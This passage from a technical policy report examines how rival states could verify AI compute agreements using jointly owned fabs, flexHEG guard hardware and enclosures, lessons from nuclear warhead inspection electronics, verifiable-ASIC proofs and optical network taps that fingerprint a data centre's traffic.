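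Joint ownership would address concerns about the building, because the two states could together choose the site, watch the construction and buy the equipment. Companies share fabs fairly often. TSMC, Bosch, Infineon and NXP jointly own a fab under construction in Dresden, which will make chips on 28 to 12 nm processes. Intel and Micron jointly owned a leading-edge memory fab in Utah until Micron bought Intel out in 2019. In both cases, the partners came from countries on friendly terms with each other.

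| Arrangement | Changes it makes difficult | What both sides must still trust | Done at a leading-edge node? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open design | in the specification and code | the fab and everything after it | for small blocks at most |
| Separate copies | in each side's own copy | the other side's copy | by commercial partners |
| Split manufacturing | targeted changes by the advanced fab | the fab that adds the upper wiring | not in any known product |
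| Jointly staffed line | changes that need help from the staff | the machines and the building | not by rival states |
| Jointly owned fab | changes that need control of the site | suppliers of machines, software and materials | for memory, by commercial partners |

### The flexHEG plan for a shared supply chain

Aarne and Petrie combine several of these arrangements. Their plan covers the security processor that would sit beside each AI chip and the enclosure around both, but not production of the AI chip itself. An international body would set a standard design and oversee production, either with its own staff or alongside the member states.

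Where feasible, the fab's machines would be locked to the agreed design unless a representative of the body authorised another. Cameras would run continuously, and each major bloc would keep at least one person on site. A party other than the manufacturer would test every chip, and chips would be assigned to testing centres at random. The finished chips would travel in tamper-evident packaging and be allocated to customers at random.

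Inspectors would also take about one finished device in a thousand for closer study. They would feed it unusual inputs, check that it disables itself when tampered with, and compare detailed images of some chips with the design. The chance of selecting at least one compromised device would be 63 percent (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) if 1,000 were compromised, and 0.1 percent if one were. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that a single compromised device may be enough to smuggle out a powerful AI model.

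They rely on the layers working together. An attacker would have to get past the people watching the fab, manipulate the random draws, control a testing centre and escape the final sample. They would also publish the procedures and pay outsiders, including intelligence agencies, to try to defeat them. Keeping the procedures secret would achieve little because the most likely attackers are the member states, which would know them anyway.

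They argue that all this would make production a poor place to attack. That is plausible for a small processor made on an older process, because inspectors can image the chip, but the argument is much weaker for an accelerator. They also expect the first version to be an improvised standard based on existing technology, with a thoroughly trusted one coming later.

### Electronics for inspecting nuclear warheads

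The closest precedent comes from nuclear disarmament. An inspector may want to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead before the owner dismantles it. The container's radiation would show this but also reveal secrets of the warhead's design. Since the late 1980s, researchers have tried to protect those secrets with the information barrier, a device that reports only pass or fail.

The host, who owns the warhead, must confirm that the device leaks nothing, which specialists call certification. The inspector must confirm that the result is genuine, which they call authentication. Alexander Glaser, a Princeton physicist, told Princeton University (2019) that authentication is difficult because a host who builds the machine and controls the room "can design a machine that always gives you a green light".

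American laboratories based several information barriers on ordinary computers. One system used five computers with Intel 386- and 486-family processors, four to collect data on plutonium and a fifth to combine the results. Its builders showed it to a Russian delegation. According to *The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*, the visitors chose a sample to be remeasured, saw the system shut down in response to an attempted breach, and examined the equipment up close.

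Russia and the United States then went further with a system called AVNG. They and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on the initial design under the Trilateral Initiative, which ran from 1996 to 2002. The United States paid for the final system, and a Russian nuclear weapons institute in Sarov built it, according to the annotated bibliography *AVNG*. According to *AVNG system objectives and concept*, the system checked whether an object contained plutonium, whether it contained more than 2 kg of it, and whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1. It displayed the results with green and red lights.

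*AVNG Authentication Features*, by Thron, MacArthur and colleagues, describes how the AVNG system's designers tried to win the Americans' trust. In open mode, the system displayed all its measurements of a non-secret sample. In secret mode, it showed only the lights. One computer made the measurements, and a second controlled what the observers could see. Data could pass only from the first to the second, so the first never received a signal indicating which mode was in use. That made it harder to program the system to give accurate results only during tests, although a program written to deceive might still have detected a test sample by its radiation.

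In June 2009 the Russians demonstrated AVNG in Sarov over three days. The American observers sat in a conference room outside the secure area, telephoned instructions to the operators and watched a video of the work each afternoon. To check that the video was genuine, they asked the operators to wave at the camera at particular moments and gave them unpredictable objects to show on camera, such as an airline baggage tag. They also chose which sample to measure next. Thron and colleagues, who include American and Russian researchers, conclude that such measures increase confidence but generally can't make it absolute.

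Luke (2010), in *AVNG as a Test Case for Cooperative Design*, judged that adversaries can design a measuring system together, "though it requires a great deal of work." The AVNG engineers met twice a year in the early stages, spoke by telephone every month and emailed freely. Their task was narrow because the two governments had already agreed what to measure and what to hide, but Luke still thought the project took much too long. Staff turnover, budgets and policymakers all contributed to the delays.

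Britain and Norway started a joint project in 2007, the first to include a state without nuclear weapons. The UK government's *UK arms control verification programme* explains that they built their first prototype to detect cobalt-60 as a stand-in for plutonium, to avoid sharing weapons knowledge. A later version, which measured the ratio of two plutonium isotopes, was light, battery-powered and built from commercial parts, including a 16 MHz 8-bit microcontroller. The team wrote its software in two languages to find out which was easier to check. They tested the device on plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012 and improved its accuracy afterwards.

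*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015) calls the device a research tool and says it would be difficult to use in a real inspection for several reasons. The two governments still concluded that designing equipment together can help both sides trust it. They recommended agreeing in detail on the data, analysis, hardware and software, and on how each side would check them. But Britain and Norway are allies, so their project provides less evidence than AVNG does about whether rivals could agree.

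### A processor from the 1970s

In *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, Kütt and Glaser (2019) tried to make the electronics simple enough to trust by using an Apple IIe computer. Its 6502 processor is a 1970s design with 4,237 transistors. TSMC's N3P process could fit that many transistors into about 19 square micrometres. The 6502's features measure about 8 micrometres, and enthusiasts have photographed the chip and reconstructed its whole circuit.

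Its age is also reassuring, because a saboteur in the 1970s would have had to anticipate a warhead inspection decades later, using a machine that nobody had yet designed.

The prototype sorts gamma rays by energy into 12 groups and compares the counts with those from a trusted reference object. If Mᵢ is the measured count in group i and Tᵢ is the reference count, the program calculates

χ² = Σ (Mᵢ − Tᵢ)² / Tᵢ

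over all 12 groups. A large χ² means that the objects differ. The main program takes up about 4,000 bytes, and a measurement at the expected radiation level lasts two to three minutes. Kütt and Glaser used small laboratory sources in place of warheads, with cobalt-60 as the genuine object and the same cobalt with a little caesium-137 as the fake. They measured each 150 times, and the results of the two sets were clearly distinct.

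Kütt and Glaser showed that a 1 MHz processor is fast enough, but an inspector would still have to confirm that the chip in the machine was a real, unaltered 6502. They left this for later work and suggested X-ray microscopy or some way of confirming the chip's age. The prototype also needs newer parts that both sides would have to check, including a high-voltage supply and a converter that turns the detector's signal into numbers.

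### Did three decades of work fail?

Cankaya concludes from this history that researchers have failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than "extremely minimal ASICs", meaning very simple custom chips. This description of the outcome is about right. Kütt and Glaser found that after thirty years nobody had demonstrated a barrier that a host would allow near secret objects and whose results an inspector would trust, and they blamed a lack of trust in the electronics. Cankaya may even overstate what minimal custom chips have achieved, because the prototypes Kütt and Glaser reviewed used commercial processors and reprogrammable chips, and none is an example of a custom chip that both sides accepted.

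The history is a weaker guide to how joint production would go. Engineers from rival states designed and demonstrated a working system of ordinary computers, but they lacked proof that it contained nothing hidden, and no treaty ever forced the two governments to decide how much proof was enough. The governments accepted simpler equipment when the measurement itself revealed no secrets. Under the New START treaty, for example, American and Russian inspectors used neutron detectors to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear.

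These projects also never tested joint chipmaking. The partners agreed on a design and then bought the processors or other electronics, so the projects don't show whether rivals could make a trusted chip in a shared fab. They do give reason to expect that complexity would cause trouble. *Authenticating Treaty Processor Systems* (Brotz, Hymel and colleagues, 2016) considered processors likely to be the hardest part of treaty equipment to verify, and an accelerator with 50 billion transistors has about 12 million times as many as a 6502 processor.

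In *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, Brotz proposes comparing the product of each development stage with the last version that both sides trusted, but many of the necessary tools are still research projects or don't exist. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a newer design in which the host supplies the hardware that handles secret data and the inspector writes its program. The inspector must still trust the host's hardware to run that program faithfully.

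Others avoid electronics for the sensitive step. In *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016) used neutrons and non-electronic detectors to confirm that two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition. *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads* (2016) also protects the secret data by physical means. These methods work because the inspector only has to compare objects, whereas an AI chip has to perform computations.

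### Export controls and suppliers

The United States and its allies control the export of much of what a shared fab would need. Since October 2022, American rules have required licences to send advanced chips and many chipmaking machines to China. They also require American citizens and residents to get a licence before helping make advanced chips there, which would cover the American members of a joint team. Moving the fab to the United States wouldn't necessarily help, since American law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign engineer as an export. The Netherlands has never allowed ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China, and it requires licences for the most advanced of the older machines. Japan added 23 types of chipmaking equipment to its own controls in 2023.

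Governments can change these rules. In December 2025 the United States said it would let Nvidia sell its H200 accelerator to approved Chinese customers, which it had previously refused to do. But sudden changes are a risk to a shared fab. For about five weeks in mid-2025, the US government stopped the main suppliers of chip design software from selling to China. A treaty would have to exempt the fab from such measures for as long as it operated.

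The fab would also depend on outside companies for as long as it ran. ASML and a few American and Japanese companies make most of the advanced equipment. Their engineers service it on site, and their software runs it. Even a Chinese verifier that owned half the fab might therefore suspect the equipment. Using Chinese equipment instead would make the other side suspicious, and for now the fab would be unable to make leading-edge chips.

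### Cost, time and who keeps the fab

In 2023 the consultancy International Business Strategies estimated that a 2 nm fab making about 50,000 wafers a month would cost about $28 billion. That is a lot for a verification system but not for an accelerator industry. At 60 large dies per wafer, the fab would make 36 million dies a year. If half of them worked and each accelerator used two, it could supply 9 million accelerators a year, more than Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026. Spread over five years, the construction cost would add about $620 to each accelerator, while a B300 sells for about $40,000. If the fab supplied only a tenth as many accelerators, construction would add about $6,200 to each. Wages, materials and lower yields would raise the cost further.

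Time is a bigger obstacle than money. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, on a 4 nm process that was already a generation behind its newest. It already had the process, the suppliers and thousands of experienced engineers, whereas rival states would first have to negotiate what each would contribute and who could see it. AVNG, a far simpler project, reached its demonstration seven years after the Trilateral Initiative ended. A shared fab that took that long would open several process generations behind unless its owners kept updating the plan.

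If the agreement collapsed, the country hosting the fab could also seize the building and machines, and the other side's engineers would go home with what they had learned. A 2025 dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, illustrates this risk. The Dutch government took the power to overrule the company's decisions, China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, and the Dutch head office stopped sending that plant wafers. Carmakers around the world ran short of simple chips.

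A site in a third country would make seizure less likely, but both sides would have to trust that country's government. The owners could also limit the value of a seized fab by keeping only small stocks of some essential materials, or by letting each side disable the most important machines. ASML can reportedly shut down its extreme-ultraviolet machines remotely. Each safeguard would also let one side stop production during an ordinary dispute.

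### When sharing could be worth it

These difficulties would be most worth accepting if an agreement relied on the accelerator's own logs. The owners would also know how many chips the fab had made, without relying on a rival's figures. China would have a strong incentive to accept the intrusion, because it would get better accelerators than SMIC can make. The United States would give up part of its lead in return for evidence it couldn't otherwise get. That could be a reasonable exchange if both states had already agreed to limit what they do with the chips, but a poor one if they were still racing.

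They might also consider it an excessive precaution. In 2023 Sisejkovic and colleagues noted that nobody had reported a hardware Trojan in actual use. Because Trojans are so hard to find, this is weak evidence that none exist, but it makes spending $28 billion to guard against them difficult to argue for.

A smaller joint project looks much easier to justify. If each of the 5.9 million accelerators Nvidia is expected to make in 2026 needed one 50 mm² security chip, made with an older process, a year's supply would take roughly 4,500 wafers before losses, at about 1,300 dies per wafer. A fab that starts 40,000 wafers a month could start them all in under four days. Both states could watch that batch from the first mask to the last test, in an existing fab in a third country. Since the chips would be small and their features large, each side could also take hundreds of them apart.

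## Surrounding an untrusted accelerator with simpler trusted hardware

Two states may not need to trust an accelerator if a simpler device that both have checked, such as a small security chip they made together, controls everything that enters and leaves it. The accelerator needs data to work on, and its results are useless until they leave it. A hidden modification would therefore have no easy way to send out secrets or deliver the results of a forbidden computation.

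FlexHEG is the most detailed version of this idea. David "davidad" Dalrymple of ARIA, a British government research funder, came up with the original concept. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) described a first design, and three longer reports followed in April 2025. The second, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), contains most of the engineering and compares ways to build each part.

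### The parts of flexHEG

The guarantee processor is a small general-purpose computer beside the accelerator. It runs the program that checks the agreed rules, and it holds a secret key for signing statements such as "this model took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train". The designers would publish the circuit and the program. Petrie and Aarne would like the processor to be about as powerful as one of the 192 processing units on an Nvidia Blackwell chip, so that it can repeat a sample of the accelerator's calculations.

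The interlock sits on the accelerator's data path. In the ideal design, all data and instructions pass through it, and the guarantee processor can read them in a buffer. The interlock also encrypts outgoing data and can block traffic. Its designers don't need to know how the accelerator works internally, so they need few of the maker's secrets.

A secure enclosure surrounds the accelerator, its memory and the other two parts. Without it, the owner could bypass the interlock with a wire.

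The update process lets states change the rules later. A phone accepts new software only if the manufacturer has signed it. A flexHEG device would instead require signatures from an agreed number of parties, so no state could change the rules alone. To keep owners from ignoring an update, the device could stop working unless it received a new licence every three months or so. Each licence would name the oldest software version still allowed. It could arrive on a disk, so the data centre would not need an internet connection.

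Owners might fear that later updates would restrict them more and more. Petrie and colleagues suggest a permanent fallback version, which might limit only how many accelerators can work together. But if somebody found a security flaw in the fallback version, nobody could force owners to stop using it.

An agreement could use these devices only for verification, in which case an owner could run anything but would have to explain any missing certificate. It could also use them to enforce rules by blocking forbidden work.

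### Following one training run

Suppose states have agreed to limit each training run to 10²⁶ operations. The operator first declares which accelerators will exchange data. Each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the devices on its list, generates a random session key, encrypts it and sends it to them. From then on, only the listed devices can decrypt what the accelerator sends. Every accelerator also restarts with empty memory and an operation count of zero.

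Training data then enters through the interlock, so a developer could cheat by doing part of the training elsewhere and bringing in the partly trained model disguised as data. To prevent this, the device hashes all incoming data. It might accept the data only if an auditor has examined data with the same hash, or if the hash appeared in a public record months earlier. Petrie and Aarne estimate that with a three-month delay, a developer who chained ten runs together to reach 10²⁷ operations would need at least 30 months.

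While the accelerator works, the guarantee processor counts its operations. Whenever the accelerator sends results to another accelerator, the interlock prepends a log with an entry for each accelerator that contributed to them. The receiving device merges this log with its own and keeps the higher count for each accelerator.

Keeping a separate entry for each accelerator prevents double counting. Suppose accelerator A does 2,000 operations and sends the result to B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, A's log lists 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which add up to the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes up about 30 bytes, so a log covering a million accelerators would take up only about 30 megabytes.

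When the finished model leaves, the guarantee processor signs a certificate containing either the whole log or, to protect the developer's secrets, just a statement that the total was under the limit. If the agreement provides for enforcement, the interlock stops passing data once the total reaches 10²⁶.

### What a modified accelerator could still do

Counting the operations is the weakest step, because they happen inside the accelerator and the interlock handles only the traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest reading the accelerator's performance counters, scanning the instructions sent to it, or estimating the count from its power use. A maker could rig the counters, or make the chip do more than its instructions specify. Power use is harder to fake, since extra work takes extra current and the meter can be outside the chip, but it gives only a rough count.

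The guarantee processor can also check the accelerator's work. The developer declares each step, such as multiplying two particular matrices, and the processor repeats a random sample. If it repeats one step in 192, it has a 95 percent chance of catching an accelerator that falsifies 576 results. But at 10 kilobytes per second for each accelerator, the declarations from a site with 100,000 accelerators total a gigabyte every second, so the guarantee processors would have to divide the analysis among themselves.

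Recomputation finds wrong answers, but a modified chip could give right answers and do undeclared work when it would otherwise be idle. To protect against this, FlexHEG relies on the fact that the undeclared results also have to leave the chip. If every outgoing byte must belong to a declared result, the chip can only hide information within those results, for instance in the last digit of each number, where a change could pass for a small rounding difference. One hidden bit in each of a billion numbers adds up to 125 megabytes. Recomputation would expose this if unmodified chips always rounded in exactly the same way. A chip could also signal through the timing of its messages. The interlock could prevent this by releasing messages on a fixed schedule, but that would reduce speed somewhat.

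No guard can make a sabotaged accelerator work. If the maker designed the chip to shut down on a certain date, for example, flexHEG doesn't help the owner.

### Where to put the interlock

The closer the interlock is to the accelerator's arithmetic, the more of the computation it covers and the more data it has to handle. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost of encrypting the data at about 75 operations per byte. For Nvidia's H100, this gives:

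| Position of the interlock | Data rate | Encryption as a share of the chip's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Between the chip and its memory | 3,000 GB/s | 11% |
| On the fast links to other accelerators | 900 GB/s | 3% |
| On the connection to the wider network | 128 GB/s | 0.5% |

They consider the network interface card the most promising place for an outside developer. This card connects an accelerator to the rest of the data centre. It already handles up to 100 gigabytes per second, often encrypts what it sends, and is a separate part that the owner can replace. Amazon fits its own cards to Nvidia racks and uses similar ones to isolate its customers from one another.

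However, the 72 accelerators in a Blackwell rack exchange data over separate links that bypass the card. At the rack's theoretical speed of 356 PFLOPS, a run of 10²⁶ operations on one rack would take about nine years, so a large training run would have to send data through the cards, but smaller jobs could stay inside the rack. The card can also read the accelerator's memory directly, but the data passes through other components on the way, and a skilled attacker could make those components return false readings.

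An interlock in the accelerator's own package could cover all the links, but Nvidia or another designer would have to build it in and update it as links get faster. Petrie and Aarne point out that an interlock on the accelerator's own die would be the hardest to tamper with. Rival states would trust that version least, though, because the fab they distrust would make it.

Petrie and colleagues say that manufacturers could make the secure processor with "standard processes", without naming one. The processor's most demanding job would be recomputation. If this took one 192nd of a B300's 1,700 mm² of silicon, it would need about 9 mm². On an older node with features five times as large, the same circuits would be slower and cover about 220 mm², more than four times the area of the 50 mm² security chip considered earlier.

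A much weaker processor might be enough. If it were a hundredth as powerful, it could repeat one step in 19,200 and would have a 95 percent chance of catching a cheat who falsified about 57,500 steps. A large training run has far more steps than that, so large-scale cheating would still be risky.

Using slower hardware is harder for the interlock, because it has to pass every byte without delay. Petrie and Aarne suggest that slower hardware could authenticate only a secret random selection of data blocks. An attacker who altered many blocks would probably be caught, but the traffic would no longer be encrypted, so anyone tapping the cable could read it.

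### Enclosures around a chip

A tamper-evident enclosure shows afterwards that somebody has opened it, while a tamper-responsive one reacts during the attack. A tamper-evident enclosure is enough if inspectors visit regularly and the state wants to appear compliant. A state that openly leaves the agreement won't care about broken seals, so an agreement that relies on the devices to enforce its rules needs tamper-responsive enclosures.

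In one type of responsive enclosure, a thin conductor winds back and forth through the walls. Drilling through it changes its electrical resistance, which a sensor detects. Other sensors detect lasers, radiation and sudden changes in temperature or voltage, and a battery keeps them running when the power is off. Alternatively, the device could derive its secret key from the electrical properties of the walls, so cutting them destroys the key.

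When the enclosure detects an attack, it erases its keys and may also destroy the accelerator. It could discharge a capacitor into the chip, ignite a small amount of reactive material on the chip's surface, or permanently set thousands of tiny switches, called antifuses, that disable its circuits. The first two methods need no change to the accelerator's die, but the antifuses would have to be built into it, and an untrusted maker could leave them out.

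Heat is the main engineering problem, because an Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts. Petrie and colleagues calculated that the heat from a 700-watt, 820 mm² chip could pass through 2 cm of solid copper with a temperature difference of 42 °C. Liquid circulating inside the enclosure could also carry heat to the wall.

It is much less certain whether any enclosure could withstand an attack by a state. In April 2025, four devices from IBM and Private Machines held the highest rating under the American standard for cryptographic hardware. Nobody had publicly broken them, though researchers had broken an older IBM model. In 2024, Petrie and colleagues thought it unclear whether a state could defeat the best enclosures. A year later, Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, at an unknown cost per device.

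That cost matters because some forms of cheating require defeating many more devices than others. If each device cost $1 million to defeat, a state might pay that to steal a single valuable model. Freeing 10,000 accelerators from a training limit would cost $10 billion and be hard to hide. Aarne and Petrie would make it even harder to hide by having devices log when they lose power, so that inspectors could ask about any outages. They would also monitor the racks with cameras and inspect randomly chosen devices.

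### Enclosures around a rack or a building

Instead of sealing each accelerator, states could seal a server tray, a rack, a larger group of racks or a whole data centre. The enclosure would then not need to fit closely around each new chip, and ordinary seals, locks and cameras could do more of the work. The size of the enclosure also determines how much traffic the guard has to handle:

| What the enclosure surrounds | Traffic that crosses it | What the guard can't check directly |
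|---|---|---|
| One accelerator | 900 GB/s to its neighbours (H100) | work inside the chip |
| A rack of 72 | up to 7,200 GB/s through 72 network cards | exchanges within the rack |
| A data centre with 100,000 accelerators running language models | about 50 GB/s, by Cankaya's estimate | nearly everything inside |

The slow links described earlier could handle the traffic at the edge of a data centre, but that traffic would carry little information about the work inside. The guard could limit what leaves the building, but could hardly tell whether the accelerators were training a forbidden model. A verifier would need other evidence for that, such as the results of recomputing samples of declared work.

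A breach of a larger enclosure also exposes more, because anyone who gets through the wall can reach every chip inside and any unencrypted data passing between them. Encrypting the links between accelerators would reduce this danger, but would again require fast guards on each one.

Repairs are another difficulty because they can require opening a sealed rack. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and hardware problems caused most of the unexpected stops. If 300 of these stops had required a technician to work on an accelerator, a sealed rack of 72 would have needed opening about every 40 days. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that a rack can stay closed after a few failures. This suits Nvidia's racks, where every accelerator connects to central switches. It is harder with Google's chips, which connect in a grid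 and have to route data around a failed neighbour.

### Making the fast chip prove its answers

Cryptography offers another way for a slow chip to check a fast one. In Zebra, a 2016 system designed by Wahby and colleagues, an advanced but untrusted fab makes a chip that computes an answer and a proof that it is right. A trusted fab uses an older process to make a second chip, which checks the proof.

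The computation must consist of layers of additions and multiplications on whole numbers, with every result reduced modulo a large prime. The slow chip starts from the claimed output and sends the fast chip randomly chosen challenges about the last layer. The fast chip's responses reduce the problem of checking that layer to checking the layer before it. This repeats until only a claim about the input remains, which the slow chip can check directly because it already has the input.

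A fast chip that gives a wrong answer can pass only if it is lucky in the questions it is asked. For 20 layers of 16,384 operations each and a prime near 2⁶¹, the probability of that is below one in a thousand trillion, however powerful the chip is.

The arrangement is worthwhile only if both chips together cost less than doing the whole computation on a trusted chip. For energy, the condition is

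v·e_old + p·e_new < N·e_old

where N is the number of operations in the computation, v the number needed to check the proof, p the number needed to produce it, and e_old and e_new the energy per operation on the two processes. Rearranged, this becomes

e_old / e_new > p / (N − v)

so checking must take fewer operations than computing, and the new process must be efficient enough to make up for the work of proving.

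In a simulated layer of 128 operations, Wahby and colleagues found that proving took 32,085 operations, or about 250 per original operation. If checking took half as many operations as the computation itself, the accelerator's newer process would have to use less than a 500th of the older trusted process's energy per operation for the scheme to save energy. Using circuit-design software, they estimated that a multiplication takes 220 nanojoules on a 350 nm process and 0.21 nanojoules on a 45 nm process, a ratio of about 1,050. Chip area and speed have to meet similar conditions.

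With a 350 nm trusted chip and a 7 nm untrusted one, Zebra performed about as well as the trusted chip alone on a 1,024-point number-theoretic transform, a relative of the Fourier transform, and two to three times better on larger ones. For 8,192 points, the trusted chip still used almost all the energy, about 17,100 microjoules compared with about 220 for the untrusted chip. These figures come from simulations and a cost model, because the researchers did not have the chips made.

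"Verifiable ASICs" concludes that Zebra outperforms running the computation on the slow trusted chip alone only when the two chips' manufacturing processes are more than a decade apart and the computation has tens of thousands of suitable operations. Even then, Zebra uses orders of magnitude more resources than trusting the fast chip. The slow chip also needs data that a trusted party has prepared in advance. At 10,000 computations a second, it would use up 10 terabytes of this data in about a day.

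AI is partly suited to such proofs because it consists mostly of multiplications and additions. But accelerators round their results at every step, and rounding takes a lot of computation to express in this kind of arithmetic. Matrix multiplication can be checked with less computation, using a method the Latvian mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in the 1970s. To test whether A × B = C for square matrices with n rows, the checker picks a random vector r and compares A(Br) with Cr. This takes 3n² multiplications instead of n³. With 8,192 rows, the checker does about 2,700 times less work than the accelerator, and the accelerator does no extra work. But the checker needs all three matrices, and it has to tolerate rounding errors, so small deliberate errors can go undetected.

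General proofs have also improved. Wahby and colleagues put the overhead of earlier provers at no less than 100,000 times the original computation, and usually more than 10 million times. In 2024, the zkLLM system proved a single pass through a 13-billion-parameter language model in under 15 minutes without revealing the model's parameters. The pass takes less than a second on a modern accelerator, so proving it still took roughly a thousand times as long or more. A verifier could practically demand such proofs for a small random sample of an AI company's work, but not for all of it.

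A proof also shows only that an answer is correct. The chip that produced the answer might have done other work or leaked the data. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the fast chip connects only to the slow one, and they mention separate power supplies and shielding as possible precautions. Proofs could replace the guarantee processor's recomputation, but the accelerator would still need an interlock and an enclosure.

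### Trusting the guard

All the states involved must trust the guard itself. They could make its processor jointly or use reprogrammable chips, whose regular structure might make them easier to inspect. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different makers, so that two could outvote a compromised third. With only two processors, the guard would have to stop whenever they disagreed. But if there are only two rival blocs, each must trust the third processor's maker, or at least believe that the maker will not side with its rival.

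The enclosure is harder to trust than the processor, because engineers can prove mathematical statements about a circuit design but have no comparable method for a wall full of sensors. A state that helped design the wall might know of a laser that could get through it undetected. Aarne and Petrie propose that each bloc design the enclosures for the other bloc's accelerators. Each would then want the enclosures it designs to be as strong as possible. The blocs would not do the same with the guarantee processor, because its designer could hide a way to restrict the other side's chips.

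If the guard is a separate device, somebody could also divert accelerators before the guards are fitted. Petrie and colleagues mention pairing each accelerator cryptographically with one guard, so that the accelerator won't run without its guard. A dishonest maker could leave the pairing out of some chips, so the verifier would still need to count the chips at the fab.

The prototypes so far have tested the concept more than its security. In August 2024 a team was building one from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. Petrie and colleagues described it as a starting point for other researchers and did not expect it to meet all their security requirements. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne mentioned a prototype that relies on detailed measurements of power use. They estimate that an outside group could develop a working system compatible with leading accelerators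 for $10 million to $100 million. Their plan includes a tamper-evident enclosure, but they leave an enclosure that could resist an openly hostile state to a separate project, perhaps by governments with access to classified research.

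## Comparing the outputs of chips that each side trusts alone

The guard in a flexHEG device is still digital hardware that rival states must both trust. Cankaya thinks the field should largely stop trying to build jointly trusted processors or accelerators. His design compares results from each side's own chips, so both sides need to inspect only simple optical parts, the cabling and the surrounding building. Some people call the design the Glass Perimeter because only light in glass fibre passes between the two sides' electronics.

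Cankaya assumes that no state trusts a chip somebody else made, even after inspecting it. He also wants the system to handle detailed rules, such as allowing only approved AI models and banning their use for fraud or covert influence campaigns. He thinks the use of an approved model for a banned purpose is the hardest violation to catch, because the chips, software and model would all be legitimate and a count of the site's operations would show nothing unusual. The verifier therefore needs evidence of each piece of work that it can examine later.

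### Recording the traffic

When a user sends a question to a language model, the question enters the data centre through an optical fibre, and the answer leaves the same way. At the boundary, a splitter divides the light so that the verifier's network tap receives a copy. In the simplest splitters, the cores of two glass fibres touch, and some of the light crosses from one to the other. These splitters have no transistors or software, so an inspector can check them with a microscope. Cankaya proposes making the splitters easy to swap, so that either side could take one to a laboratory at short notice.

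The tap computes a hash of each group of data packets. It has no information about where an answer begins or ends, or whether the data is an answer. A device with such a simple job can work without software, which leaves an attacker little to exploit. Cankaya suggests in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that its logic could even be simple enough to inspect physically.

But the verifier built the tap, and all the prover's confidential traffic passes through it, so the prover has to control what the tap sends out. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of the tap's output, which it compares with hashes calculated from its own record of the traffic. The output then goes through a relay built by the prover, which turns the light into an electrical signal and back into fresh light, and sends the hashes on its own schedule. This removes any message hidden in the light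 or its timing. The verifier has no reason to trust the relay, so another splitter returns a copy of the relay's output to the verifier's equipment, which can detect a changed or missing hash.

Hashes alone do not prevent secret messages in the traffic itself. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) therefore add an "active warden", a device that rewrites parts of each packet before passing it on. A sender could hide information in packet fields that hold arbitrary values, so the warden sets most of these fields to a standard value. It also releases the packets on a fixed schedule.

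Some fields have to be unpredictable, or outsiders could hijack a connection. If one side chose these values, it could hide a message in them, so the two sides generate them together with a "coin flip" protocol. Each side picks a random number and sends the other a hash of it. Once both hashes have arrived, the sides reveal their numbers and combine them bit by bit, writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ. If one side picked 0110 and the other 1011, the result is 1101. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed to its number before seeing the other's. Both sides receive a copy of the warden's output and can check that the warden used the right values, so it doesn't matter who built it.

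The prover might also worry that the verifier could work out the text behind a hash by guessing. If each hash covered a single token and everything else in the packet were predictable, the verifier could easily hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a model's vocabulary in advance. Longer stretches of text are much harder to guess. A specialised chip that computes 200 trillion hashes a second can compute about 5 × 10²⁰ in a month. If about 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow each token, the chip could try every sequence of six tokens in that time, or about half of all sequences of seven. Ten tokens give 10³⁰ possibilities, which two billion such chips would need a month to try. Cankaya and colleagues therefore recommend that each hash cover at least ten tokens.

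Hashing tokens in larger groups also saves storage, but the verifier then has to re-run more work to check a single hash. With one hash per token, which takes the most storage, a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips would produce 200 petabytes of hashes a year. The prover would also have to keep 1,260 petabytes of outgoing traffic. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the disks for that traffic would cost about €22.5 million.

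### Checking a record

Weeks or years later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the prover to account for them. The request enters the data centre over a one-way link, which has a laser only at the sending end and a light sensor only at the receiving end. The prover uses splitters to check that nothing travels backwards.

The prover then brings the original traffic, the model and the settings it used into an isolated room inside its own data centre, so no confidential data leaves the site. The room contains at least three computers, one each from the prover, the verifier and a third party, ideally with different hardware and software. Each computer receives the same data, checks that it matches the hash, reruns the computation and compares the result with the recorded answer. It then checks whether the work was allowed, perhaps using another AI model. If the computers agree,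 a short verdict leaves the room through splitters and a relay like those at the tap.

| Step | Who supplies the equipment | Why the verifier accepts it | Why the prover accepts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the traffic | either side | it has inspected the splitter | it has inspected the splitter |
| Hashing | verifier | it built the tap | it recalculates everything the tap sends |
| Passing on the hashes | prover | it gets a copy of what the relay sends | it built the relay |
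| Storing the traffic | prover | any later change would alter the hash | the data stays on its own disks |
| Choosing records | verifier | it makes the choice | it has inspected the one-way link |
| Re-execution | each side and a third party | it trusts its own computer | it trusts its own computer, and the room is sealed |
| Releasing the verdict | prover | it gets a copy of what the relay sends | nothing leaves unless its own computer agrees |

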